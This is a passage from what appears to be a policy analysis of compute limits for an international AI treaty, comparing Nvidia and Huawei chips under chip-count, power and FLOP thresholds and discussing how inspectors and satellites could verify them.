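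### Why the percentages are not like for like

| Source | Chips | Model | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | About 6,000 Ascend | 718 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 30.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 64 Ascend 910C | 7 billion, dense | 48.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 384 Ascend 910C | 505 billion, mixture of experts | 19.1% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 6,144 B300 | 501 billion, mixture of experts | 21% steady, 18% average |
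| He and colleagues | 2 H100 | 1 billion, dense | 48.5%, then 50.8% |
| He and colleagues | 2 Ascend 910 | 1 billion, dense | 40.2%, then 46.4% |

The type and size of the model matter more here than who made the chip. On the same kind of chip, Sun and colleagues reached 48.0% with a small "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and 19.1% with a large mixture of experts. He and colleagues found a similar drop on H100s, where a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts reached only 23.5% with standard software. So Reflection's 21% is not especially low for the kind of model it was training.

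Faster chips are also harder to keep busy. Suppose a chip computes at its rated speed for 10 milliseconds in each step and then waits 10 milliseconds for data, so its utilisation is 50%. A chip twice as fast on the same network would compute for 5 milliseconds and still wait 10, so it would finish the step in 15 milliseconds instead of 20, but its utilisation would be only 33%. At rated speeds, a B300 can do about 2,500 operations in the time it takes to send one byte over its fastest links, compared with roughly 1,950 for a 910C. The difference is modest, and the Pangu team says its own chips also have a lot of computing power relative to their bandwidth.

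Developers also count operations differently. Reflection counts six per active parameter for each token and leaves out the core of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another and accounts for about 2% of the total in its model. Sun and colleagues include attention. By Reflection's rule, Pangu's 39 billion active parameters and 1.46 million tokens per second give about 57 TFLOP/s per chip. That equals 30% utilisation only if the chip's rated speed is 190 TFLOP/s, but Sun and colleagues' figures imply about 353 TFLOP/s for each of the two dies in a 910C. If Pangu's chips were about as fast as one of these dies, their utilisation by Reflection's rule would be about 16%. The Pangu team presumably counted more operations or assumed a lower rated speed, so the 30% and 21% figures can't show that Huawei's chips had higher utilisation.

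Comparing how much useful arithmetic each chip delivered is more informative. Reflection's model and the 505-billion-parameter one are similar in size and type. A B300 at 21% utilisation delivered about 470 TFLOP/s and a 910C delivered about 135, a ratio of 3.5. Their rated speeds differ by a factor of 2.9 to 3.2, depending on the figure used for the 910C. The gap was thus roughly 10% to 20% wider in real training, close to what He and colleagues' results suggest for a much smaller model.

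The agreement may be partly luck. Sun and colleagues' figure covers 21 steps on 384 chips, and a cluster of 6,000 would probably lose more time to communication between chips. Reflection was also training its first open model, and a more experienced developer might get more out of the same Nvidia chips. Both suggest that the true gap is wider.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

Since DeepSeek's failure with R2, other Chinese developers have trained large models on domestic hardware. The clearest case is China Telecom's Xing4 family. According to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the company pretrained one Xing4 model, with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips using Chinese software frameworks. Pretraining, the first stage of training, needs thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks.

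Other cases are less conclusive. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained on local chips, including Meituan's LongCat-2.0-Preview, but describes Chinese laboratories as still experimenting with the earlier stages of training. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that the team used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) also describes post-training DeepSeek's V4 models on Ascend hardware. Post-training refines an existing model, and doing so on 1,000 chips is a much easier test than pretraining on 8,000. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful at running models but struggling with training.

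DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. Industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) say the company plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. A successful run would show that Huawei's software now works for a demanding outside customer, which Pangu could not show.

These projects are still small. At the 910C's rated speed of 0.78 PFLOP/s, China Telecom's 8,192 chips total about 6,400 PFLOP/s, a sixth of what the reference job needs. At 30% utilisation, they would take about 600 days to finish it.

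### The effect on the reference job

If utilisation falls from 30% to 20%, a developer needs 50% more chips to finish the reference job in 100 days. The table holds utilisation at 30% for Nvidia's customers, who would need 15,400 B200s, and varies it for Huawei's customers. The power ratios are probably a little high because they assume that a chip draws as much power while waiting as while computing.

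| Utilisation on Ascend | Ascend 910Cs needed | Chips, Huawei ÷ Nvidia | Power, Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49,500 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 27% | 55,000 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 59,400 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 74,200 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

The measured runs fit the two middle rows best, so real training probably widens the rated gap by about 10% to 20%. It would not be very surprising if the gap did not widen, or if it widened by 50%. The reference job would need about six times as many Ascends as China Telecom used, and a network that works for 8,000 chips may do much worse with 50,000. Companies also tend to publish the runs that worked. DeepSeek's attempt at R2 produced no utilisation figure, though it must have taken both companies a good deal of time. Better software could shrink the gap. In He and colleagues' work, agents overtook the standard software on Ascend in three to five rounds, compared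 with about 12 to 20 on the H100.

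## Limits on the number of chips

A chip-count limit caps the number of accelerators a cluster, company or country may have, however fast each one is. It is the easiest compute threshold to state and probably the easiest to check. With current hardware, though, it disadvantages Chinese developers more than a power limit would.

Few detailed proposals limit the raw number of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found thresholds in four, all in FLOP or FLOP/s. Yet seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, and six would track new chips from production. Even under a limit weighted by performance, officials must first count the chips, then multiply by each chip's rated speed.

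### Declaring, tagging and counting

Negotiators first have to define which chips the limit covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, covers specialised circuits designed mainly for AI work and other hardware that developers could repurpose for it. The treaty leaves the precise wording to an annex, and the researchers acknowledge that there is no sharp distinction between AI chips and other chips. They suggest that inspectors could recognise today's AI chips partly by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

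A definition that required HBM would probably leave half of Huawei's 2026 Ascend output outside the limit. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950PR, which probably has no HBM, will make up 750,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei produces that year. But a very broad definition could threaten privacy. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if developers learned to pool gaming chips for training, monitoring those chips could be seriously intrusive.

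Once the definition is settled, governments declare their chips. MIRI's draft treaty gives each government 120 days to move its AI clusters, apart from very small ones, into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' type, quantity, location and serial numbers. The government must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so a government can't report chips as broken and secretly use them elsewhere.

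Inspectors then check a random sample against the register. Suppose an operator has moved a tenth of its declared chips to a secret site and left dummies in their place. An inspector who tests 50 chips at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one dummy. If the operator has replaced only 1% of the chips, the inspector must test about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Inspectors can't reliably verify chips by reading their labels alone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to smuggle AI servers to China and that the scheme used non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. A cryptographic key inside a chip is harder to copy than a sticker, and the chip can use it to prove its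 identity when switched on. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a capable government that had physical possession of the chip.

Avellar and Grunewald propose another check: inspectors pick a serial number, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send in that chip. This would disrupt operators very little, since they already replace faulty chips. One US supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its advanced Nvidia chips a year, equivalent to 90 chips in a cluster of 20,000. Chips can also show roughly where they are by replying to a server at a known location, because the delay puts an upper limit on their distance from it. Nvidia is developing a version of this for its own chips. Huawei's chips would need one too, and each government would have to trust the other's hardware.

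All of these checks apply only to chips that a government has declared. To find the rest, inspectors would compare what they count with production and trade records:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − certified destruction

If the declared sites hold fewer chips than this, some have gone elsewhere. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, so production is fairly easy to watch. In China, inspectors would need access to SMIC and to memory makers such as CXMT.

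The initial stock of chips is much less certain. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is 50 times a limit of 20,000. For its register to be complete, China would also have to list any smuggled Nvidia chips, which it would be unlikely to do unless the United States promised not to use the register in prosecutions.

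Despite these gaps, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 MW, and about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity. Most data centres have no AI chips, so inspectors who searched building by building would waste many visits. Inspectors can also count chips without seeing anyone's code or data.

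Only a treaty is likely to provide this kind of access. Without one, a government with a deterrence trigger of 20,000 chips would have to estimate its rival's total from buildings, cooling equipment and purchases, and would need to know which types of chips the buildings held.

### A limit of 20,000 chips

In a 16-bit format, the reference job needs about 15,400 of Nvidia's B200s (38,600 ÷ 2.5) or 49,500 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs (38,600 ÷ 0.78). If both governments set a trigger at 20,000 chips in one cluster, the Chinese project is almost 30,000 chips over it and the American project is 4,600 under it, even though both do the same amount of training. Any trigger between 15,400 and 49,500 chips would likewise apply only to the Chinese project.

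The calculation also works in reverse. If each side has exactly 20,000 chips and runs them for 100 days at 30% utilisation, they perform:

- B200: 20,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP
- Ascend 910C: 20,000 × 0.78 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 8,640,000 ≈ 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The American cluster does more than the whole reference job, while the Chinese cluster does 40% of it and would need about 247 days to finish. At 25% to 27% utilisation, which seems more realistic for Ascend chips, the Chinese cluster's total falls to about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

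A Chinese developer could try to get around a limit on chips per cluster by dividing 49,500 chips among three linked sites. Scher and Thiergart expect training across distant sites to become practical for governments, which could easily afford it even if it cost 30% more. MIRI's draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast links between them or work together on a task. Inspectors would then have to examine network connections as well as count chips. The American developer, with 15,400 chips, would not need to split its cluster.

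### The same limit with 2026 chips

The gap is wider with newer chips. Nvidia's specifications for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips list 160,000 PFLOP/s in BF16, or 4 PFLOP/s per chip. The table assumes 30% utilisation throughout, which probably overstates Rubin's advantage because faster chips are harder to use fully.

| Chip | Chips for the reference job, BF16 | Chips for the reference job, FP8 | Training by 20,000 chips in 100 days, BF16 |
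|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 49,500 | No native FP8 | 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ascend 950DT | 70,000 | 38,600 | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| B200 | 15,400 | 7,700 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| B300 | 17,000 | 8,600 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Rubin | 9,600 | 2,200 | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

For the same computing power in BF16, a developer needs 4.1 times as many 950DTs as B300s and 7.3 times as many 950DTs as Rubins. In FP8, a developer needs 17.5 times as many 950DTs as Rubins. For 16-bit training, a fixed limit on the number of chips has become stricter for Huawei's customers, because the 950DT is slower than the 910C, and looser for Nvidia's, because Rubin is faster than the B200.

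It is hard to choose one trigger that suits both countries. The trigger would have to be below 9,600 chips to detect the reference job on Rubins in BF16. A Chinese cluster of 9,600 Ascend 950DTs would reach it too, although it would need two years to finish the job. If the American developer trained in FP8, the trigger would have to be below 2,200 chips.

### Packages, dies and silicon area

A treaty that limits the number of chips also has to define a chip. The figures so far count each finished package as one chip. The 910C, the 950DT, Blackwell chips such as the B200 and B300, and Rubin all have two main logic dies per package, so counting dies would double every figure and leave the ratios unchanged, but counting square millimetres of logic silicon would change the ratios. The table shows how many times as many units Huawei's customers need as Nvidia's customers for the same 16-bit job,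 assuming each Nvidia die is 850 mm².

| Unit | 910C compared with B200 | 950DT compared with B300 | 950DT compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 3.2 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Logic die | 3.2 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Area of logic silicon | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

Measuring by area is better for China because Huawei's dies are smaller. For the 950DT, it cuts the disadvantage by more than half.

Counting dies instead of packages would mainly help developers with older chips. An H100 has one logic die and a B200 has two. Under a package count, each chip uses the same share of the limit, although the B200 is 2.5 times as fast. Per die, the B200 is only about 1.3 times as fast. DeepSeek, which trained V3 on chips related to the H100, would prefer the die count on this point.

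The amount of hardware a chip limit allows can depend heavily on the unit it counts. For example, Nvidia renamed its Rubin rack from NVL144 to NVL72. If a treaty had taken the number of chips from the product name, a limit of 20,000 chips would have allowed 138 racks under the old name and 277 under the new one.

Even "die" needs a careful definition. Nvidia's Rubin has separate small dies for moving data in and out, which leave more room for arithmetic on the main dies. A definition would penalise Nvidia for this design if it included the small dies and reward it if it didn't. Stacked chips raise a similar problem for limits on area. If inspectors measured only a chip's footprint, a second layer of logic would not count towards the limit. Nvidia would benefit first, since it plans stacked logic for 2028 and Huawei's first stacked Ascend is due in 2030.

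Packages are the easiest unit to inspect. A limit on the number or area of dies would be fairer to China but harder to verify, because dies are inside the packages and inspectors would have to rely on the manufacturer's drawings or open a sample.

### The incentive to build bigger chips

A limit on only the number of chips gives each side a reason to make every chip as powerful as possible, much as limits on missiles gave the superpowers a reason to put more warheads on each one. An American operator with 20,000 B200s could replace them with the same number of Rubins and get 1.6 times the speed in BF16, or 3.5 times in FP8.

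Nvidia has more ways than Huawei to fit more computing power into each package. TSMC's largest packages are due to grow from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. If logic keeps the same share of the space, each package could hold about 2.5 times as much logic. With stacking, Nvidia's 2028 chips should also have nearly four times as many transistors per square millimetre as Huawei's. These advantages multiply, and Nvidia would benefit from both under a limit on the number of packages.

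Huawei could respond by putting four 400 mm² dies in each package instead of two, which would be cheaper than making larger dies because fewer of the larger dies would work. The reference job would then need about 35,000 Ascend packages instead of 70,000, with no increase in total silicon.

China is also fairly strong in packaging. Epoch AI notes that companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have gained expertise and scale over decades of assembling chips. But if Nvidia also doubled the silicon in its packages, the ratio between the countries would return to its original level, and both could do twice as much training under the same limit.

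MIRI's draft would restrict research on faster and more efficient AI chips and let its governing council cap annual production. These rules would keep a limit on the number of chips from loosening over time. They would also preserve Nvidia's lead, which would give China good reason to object.

### The case for a plain count

A plain count still has one large advantage, because inspectors from both countries can look at the same racks and agree on a number. They would find it harder to agree on how much weight to give each chip. The 950DT is about 30% slower than the 910C in BF16, but its FP8 speed is higher than the 910C's BF16 speed. Negotiators could reasonably rank either chip higher, and they would have to revisit the question with each new generation. A plain count avoids that argument, but it is a poor measure of how much training a cluster can do.

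The difference in chip efficiency is easier to accept when the limit is very low. In FP8, 100 Rubins would need about six years for the reference job, and 100 Ascend 950DTs would need more than a century. The ratio is still 17.5, but neither cluster could finish in a useful time. A plain chip count could therefore work quite well as the threshold above which inspectors monitor a cluster, even if it would be a bad threshold for a ban.

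Small clusters are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody tries to hide them. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and has the same sort of cooling equipment as an ordinary commercial building. Low limits, at which chip differences matter least, therefore depend most on complete registers and production records.

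## Limits on electrical power

A power limit caps the electricity that a cluster, a site or a country may use for AI. It avoids the argument over what counts as a chip, because a megawatt is the same in both countries. It is also somewhat less unequal than a chip limit, since Huawei's 2025 systems need 3.2 times as many chips as Nvidia's to do the same 16-bit work, but about 2.3 times as much power.

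Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Six would use satellites and five would monitor power consumption, but none would cap it. Planners have so far treated power mainly as evidence of computing. Power consumption may be some of the best evidence available to a government that wants to enforce a deterrence trigger without inspectors.

### Where to put the meter

The reference job needs 38,600 PFLOP/s of rated speed. At 0.81 MW per 1,000 PFLOP/s on Nvidia's GB200 systems and 1.86 MW on Huawei's CloudMatrix, it draws:

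- GB200 NVL72: 38.6 × 0.81 ≈ 31 MW
- CloudMatrix 384: 38.6 × 1.86 ≈ 72 MW

Over 100 days, or 2,400 hours, that comes to about 75 GWh for the American run and 173 GWh for the Chinese one.

These figures cover only the AI systems and the networks inside them. A data centre also powers other computing equipment. Cooling, lighting and losses in electrical conversion use more power, which engineers account for with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power of the whole site divided by the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centres adds 14% for the other computing equipment, then assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

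| What the limit covers | Reference job on GB200 | Reference job on CloudMatrix |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 31 MW | 72 MW |
| All computing equipment | 35 MW | 82 MW |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.2 | 43 MW | 98 MW |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.4 | 50 MW | 115 MW |

In every row, a 50 MW trigger applies only to the Chinese run, but in the last row the American site is just below it at 49.6 MW. A treaty therefore has to name the point of measurement. If it caps the whole site's power, operators can also gain computing power by improving their cooling. An operator that cuts its PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 can run 17% more equipment under the same limit.

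Negotiators could instead cap the grid connection, the maximum power that a utility has agreed to supply. This figure is usually documented, but it leaves out power that a site generates itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, while aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35.

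A fourth option is to cap energy use over a year. A limit in gigawatt-hours restricts the total amount of training, whereas a limit in megawatts restricts only its pace. A yearly allowance of 100 GWh for AI systems would cover the reference job on GB200s with a quarter of the allowance left over, but only 58% of the job on CloudMatrix. However, serving a model to customers also uses electricity, so a popular chatbot could use up the whole allowance without any training.

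Power meters inside data centres could make any of these limits fairly easy to check at declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes such meters for the more ambitious purpose of testing whether the work an operator declares accounts for all the computing its chips have done. Checking a plain power limit would require only the total power used.

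### What 50 MW buys

If each side runs 50 MW of AI systems for 100 days at 30% utilisation, they perform:

- GB200 NVL72: 62,100 PFLOP/s × 0.30 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP
- CloudMatrix 384: 26,800 PFLOP/s × 0.30 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

The American developer finishes the reference job in 62 days and the Chinese one in 144. At the 25% to 27% utilisation that seems more realistic for Ascend chips, the Chinese developer would need 80 to 86 MW to finish in 100 days.

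Any power threshold between 31 and 72 MW would apply to one side and not the other. The equivalent range for chip counts, 15,400 to 49,500, is proportionally wider. A government choosing between these two crude thresholds would therefore treat the sides more equally by using power, at least on 2025 hardware.

### How a fixed limit loosens

Chips do more work per watt each year, so a fixed limit in megawatts allows more training each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the reference job on American hardware would need 12 MW after two years instead of 31 MW, and a 50 MW cluster could do four times as much training after three years.

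Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Nebraska had computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s in September 2026, converted by rated 8-bit speed, using 237 MW of electricity for computing. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Capacity per megawatt would rise from about 840 H100-equivalents to 2,290, a factor of 1.65 a year. If a treaty froze the site at 237 MW, Google could still more than double its capacity by replacing the chips.

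No comparable long-run rate of efficiency improvement for Chinese chips appears to be public. The Chinese rate is probably slower, because export controls hold back SMIC's manufacturing processes. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.3 a year in China and 1.6 in the United States. After three years, a fixed power limit would allow American developers 4.1 times as much training as at the start and Chinese developers 2.2 times. Chinese chips would then need about 4.3 times as much power per unit of computation as American chips, up from 2.3 times.

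Negotiators could lower the limit each year as chips improve, but they would have to choose between the American and Chinese rates of improvement. If they used the American rate, American developers could do the same amount of training every year, while Chinese developers in the example would be down to about 54% of their original amount after three years, even though their hardware had improved. If negotiators used the Chinese rate, American developers could do more training each year. This problem may outlast the corresponding one for chip counts, because putting more silicon in each package does little to save power.

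### Finding a data centre from outside

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. Epoch AI's analysts search satellite images for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation, where power arrives from the grid. These features distinguish a data centre from a warehouse of the same size, which would have loading bays instead.

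The analysts then count the cooling units and measure their fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products converts these measurements into cooling capacity, and from there into power:

power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document implied almost exactly the same figure.

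Epoch AI puts the error at a factor of 1.4 or less in 80% of cases. For the reference job, an observer would therefore usually estimate the power draw of the American computing equipment at 25 to 50 MW and that of the Chinese equipment at 59 to 115 MW. Because those ranges do not overlap, a rival could use satellite observations to enforce a 50 MW trigger with some confidence, and the trigger would nearly always apply only to the Chinese cluster.

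Larger errors also occur. Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious outdoor fans, although one building can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips get hotter.

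Satellite images also do not show which chips a site holds, and analysts need to know a good deal about the hardware to estimate computation well from power. If American analysts saw a Chinese site with 82 MW of computing equipment and assumed that it held Ascends, they would infer that it could complete roughly one reference job in 100 days. If it held smuggled GB200s, the true figure would be 2.3 times as high.

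Other evidence can narrow the estimate. At Colossus, the local utility had said that one substation would supply 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that a nearby substation of similar size would supply about the same, and the utility later confirmed that figure. Substations in China are often inside plain rectangular buildings, which makes such comparisons harder, though cables still come out of the buildings.

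Ordinary satellite photographs are better at tracking construction than at showing whether a finished site is running. Thermal images may help show whether it is. SatVu, a company that sells them, launched a satellite in March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources 3.5 metres apart. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promotes the images as a way to tell when a data centre goes live, from the heat of its chillers and substations. The physics is plausible, but the claim comes from the vendor, and the images would still not show what hardware was running inside.

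Electricity records provide a further check, because a data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also run around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, and the United States has 137 known ones with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A foreign government would also need the utility's cooperation, or a spy, to see the records. An operator can keep its electricity use out of them by generating its own power, although rows of gas turbines are visible from above.

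More of this evidence is public in the United States than in China. American developers have to file air-quality permits for their generators, and local governments often post them online. Utilities make public statements, and residents sometimes commission aerial photographs. Epoch AI warns that permit availability varies greatly around the world. The Chinese government can therefore learn much about American sites from public documents, while the US government has to rely more on satellites and intelligence agencies to learn about Chinese ones.

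### What each side can hide

A secret Chinese cluster has to be larger and give off more heat than an American one that does the same work. The table assumes that each hidden site has 10 MW of AI systems, which is near the limit of reliable satellite detection, that utilisation is 30%, and that training one model across several sites causes no loss of speed.

| | GB200 | CloudMatrix |
|---|---|---|
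| Rated speed in 10 MW | 12,400 PFLOP/s | 5,400 PFLOP/s |
| Reference job at one site | 311 days | 719 days |
| Sites needed to finish in 100 days | 4 | 8 |

An American developer could complete the reference job at a single site in a little over ten months. A Chinese developer would need almost two years, or a second site. Each additional site brings more deliveries, more staff who might disclose the work and another network connection to explain. The deterrence trigger therefore puts the less efficient side at a disadvantage in two ways, since that side crosses it sooner and has more trouble concealing the crossing.

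In both cases, a cluster's size affects how much it stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 10 MW cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 m², where an array of cooling towers looks out of place. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1 MW cluster can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A cluster of that size provides about 1,240 PFLOP/s with GB200s or 540 PFLOP/s with CloudMatrix.

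Less efficient chips mostly increase the heat a cluster must remove, not the floor space it needs. Li (2026), in *GT Economic Investigates*, describes a Chinese supercluster with 100,000 domestic AI cards in a hall of about 2,000 m² in Zhengzhou. The article is from a state-run newspaper and does not give enough information to compare the cards with Ascends or H100s. Although a less efficient cluster's cooling equipment is harder to shrink, the article suggests that the cluster need not fill an enormous building.

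The same principle applies to data centers under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) calculates that a 200 MW cluster on the seabed could escape detection by thermal satellites if a current of at least 0.17 metres per second carried its heat away. The surface would then warm by no more than 0.3°C, which natural variation would mask. The required current rises in proportion to the heat, so a cluster of the same width that gave off 2.3 times as much heat would need a current of about 0.39 metres per second.

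Teague and colleagues nevertheless consider the seabed an unlikely hiding place, mainly because large clusters need constant repairs. Clusters are easier to hide in mines, and easier still in ordinary industrial buildings, where equipment can arrive in normal shipments and staff can come and go without arousing suspicion. An industrial disguise could partly offset China's disadvantage, because a factory that already draws 100 MW has the substation and steady load that a hidden cluster needs, and another 10 or 20 MW might not attract attention.

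Scher and Thiergart doubt that limits on electrical power would do much to stop a developer who spreads a training run over many small sites. Running 5,000 H100s takes 6 MW, only about as much as 5,500 American homes use. By the ratios used here, the same rated speed would take about 4 MW on GB200s and 9 MW on CloudMatrix. Scher and Thiergart also point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a determined government could probably power a covert project without the public grid.

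That argument is strong for clusters of a few megawatts and weaker for a project on the scale of the reference job. Four hidden American sites and eight hidden Chinese sites are both plausible, but a rival would have twice as many chances to detect a Chinese site, and finding one would be enough to make it ask about the others. Both countries will need fewer sites as chips improve.

### Electricity in the two countries

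Without a limit on electrical power, a developer can make up for inefficient chips by using more electricity, and China has far more of it. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kWh in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. The Chinese government plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the entire European Union has installed.

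China also seems to have spare generating capacity. Installed capacity reached 4,040 GW in June 2026, and peak demand set a record of 1,551 GW in July, according to National Energy Administration figures cited in Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026). Comparing the two figures overstates the margin, because almost half of the capacity is solar and wind, which cannot always run when demand is highest. Still, a 72 MW cluster is about 0.005% of peak demand, so the extra 41 MW that the reference job needs on Ascends would make little difference to China's grid.

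American developers have more trouble getting power. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the country has enough electricity but has difficulty delivering it where it is needed. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. Waiting times for important grid components have doubled in three years.

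*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the power going to American data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2%. An insurance executive interviewed for the article expects 50% to 60% of projects to miss developers' one-to-two-year schedules. Shortages of skilled workers and equipment add to the delays, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). Politics also adds to the delays, as voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. Many companies have responded by building their own gas plants.

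China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, and OpenAI has warned that this "electron gap" threatens American leadership in AI. But China also needs about 2.3 times as much electricity per unit of computation, so an equal share of each country's supply would power roughly equal amounts of 16-bit training. China does not, however, have enough chips to use such a share.

The extra electricity also costs little compared with the chips, so a Chinese company that can get the chips has little reason to forgo them because of the power bill. The reference job uses about 98 GWh more on CloudMatrix than on GB200s, before cooling. At an assumed 10 cents per kWh, that costs about $10 million. The 49,500 Ascends would cost around $1 billion if each sold for $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for the newer 950DT. Even if the cluster ran continuously for four years, the extra electricity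 would cost only about $140 million.

Under a limit of 50 MW per cluster, the developer could no longer make up for less efficient chips by paying for more power. The extra 41 MW, otherwise a minor expense, would put the project over the limit. China would give up the use of power it has in abundance, while American developers would accept a limit on power that many of them already struggle to obtain.

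## Limits on training FLOP and on H100-equivalents

A limit on training FLOP caps the arithmetic that goes into a model, whatever chips do the work and however much power they draw. The reference job therefore counts the same in both countries:

- B200: 15,400 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 8,640,000 ≈ 10^26 FLOP
- Ascend 910C: 49,500 × 0.78 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 8,640,000 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

Lower utilisation doesn't change the total useful FLOP a training run requires. A Chinese developer that reaches 25% utilisation instead of 30% needs 59,400 chips, but the run still takes 10^26 FLOP of useful arithmetic. A trigger of 20,000 chips or 50 MW applies only to the Chinese version of the run, whereas any FLOP threshold applies to both the Chinese and US versions or to neither.

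A limit in H100-equivalents is a compromise that caps hardware, as a chip count does, but weights each chip by its rated speed. Negotiators therefore need to agree on how to convert between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's.

### What stays unequal

An equal count doesn't make the job equally easy to do.

| Reference job | B200 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP counted | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Chips tied up for 100 days | 15,400 | 49,500 |
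| Energy for the AI systems | 75 GWh | 173 GWh |
| Electricity at 10 cents per kWh | $7.5 million | $17 million |
| Time with 20,000 chips | 77 days | 247 days |

The chips cost far more than the electricity. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for the newest models, a developer would pay about $690 million for enough B300s to do the job in 100 days, or $1.4 billion for enough Ascend 950DTs.

Less efficient chips would make training slower and more expensive for Chinese developers even without a limit. A cap on FLOP sets the same ceiling on training for both countries, whereas a cap on chips or power would give China a lower one. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have much less reason to object to a FLOP cap.

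The remaining differences also matter less when the limit is low. A run of 10^24 FLOP over 100 days takes about 154 B200s or 495 Ascend 910Cs. With the newest chips, the hardware would cost roughly $7 million in the United States and $14 million in China, a negligible amount for either government.

A cap on training FLOP doesn't restrict how many copies of a finished model each country runs, so the country with more computing power can still run more of them.

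### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty sets its main limits in FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement gives these rules:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in monitored facilities |

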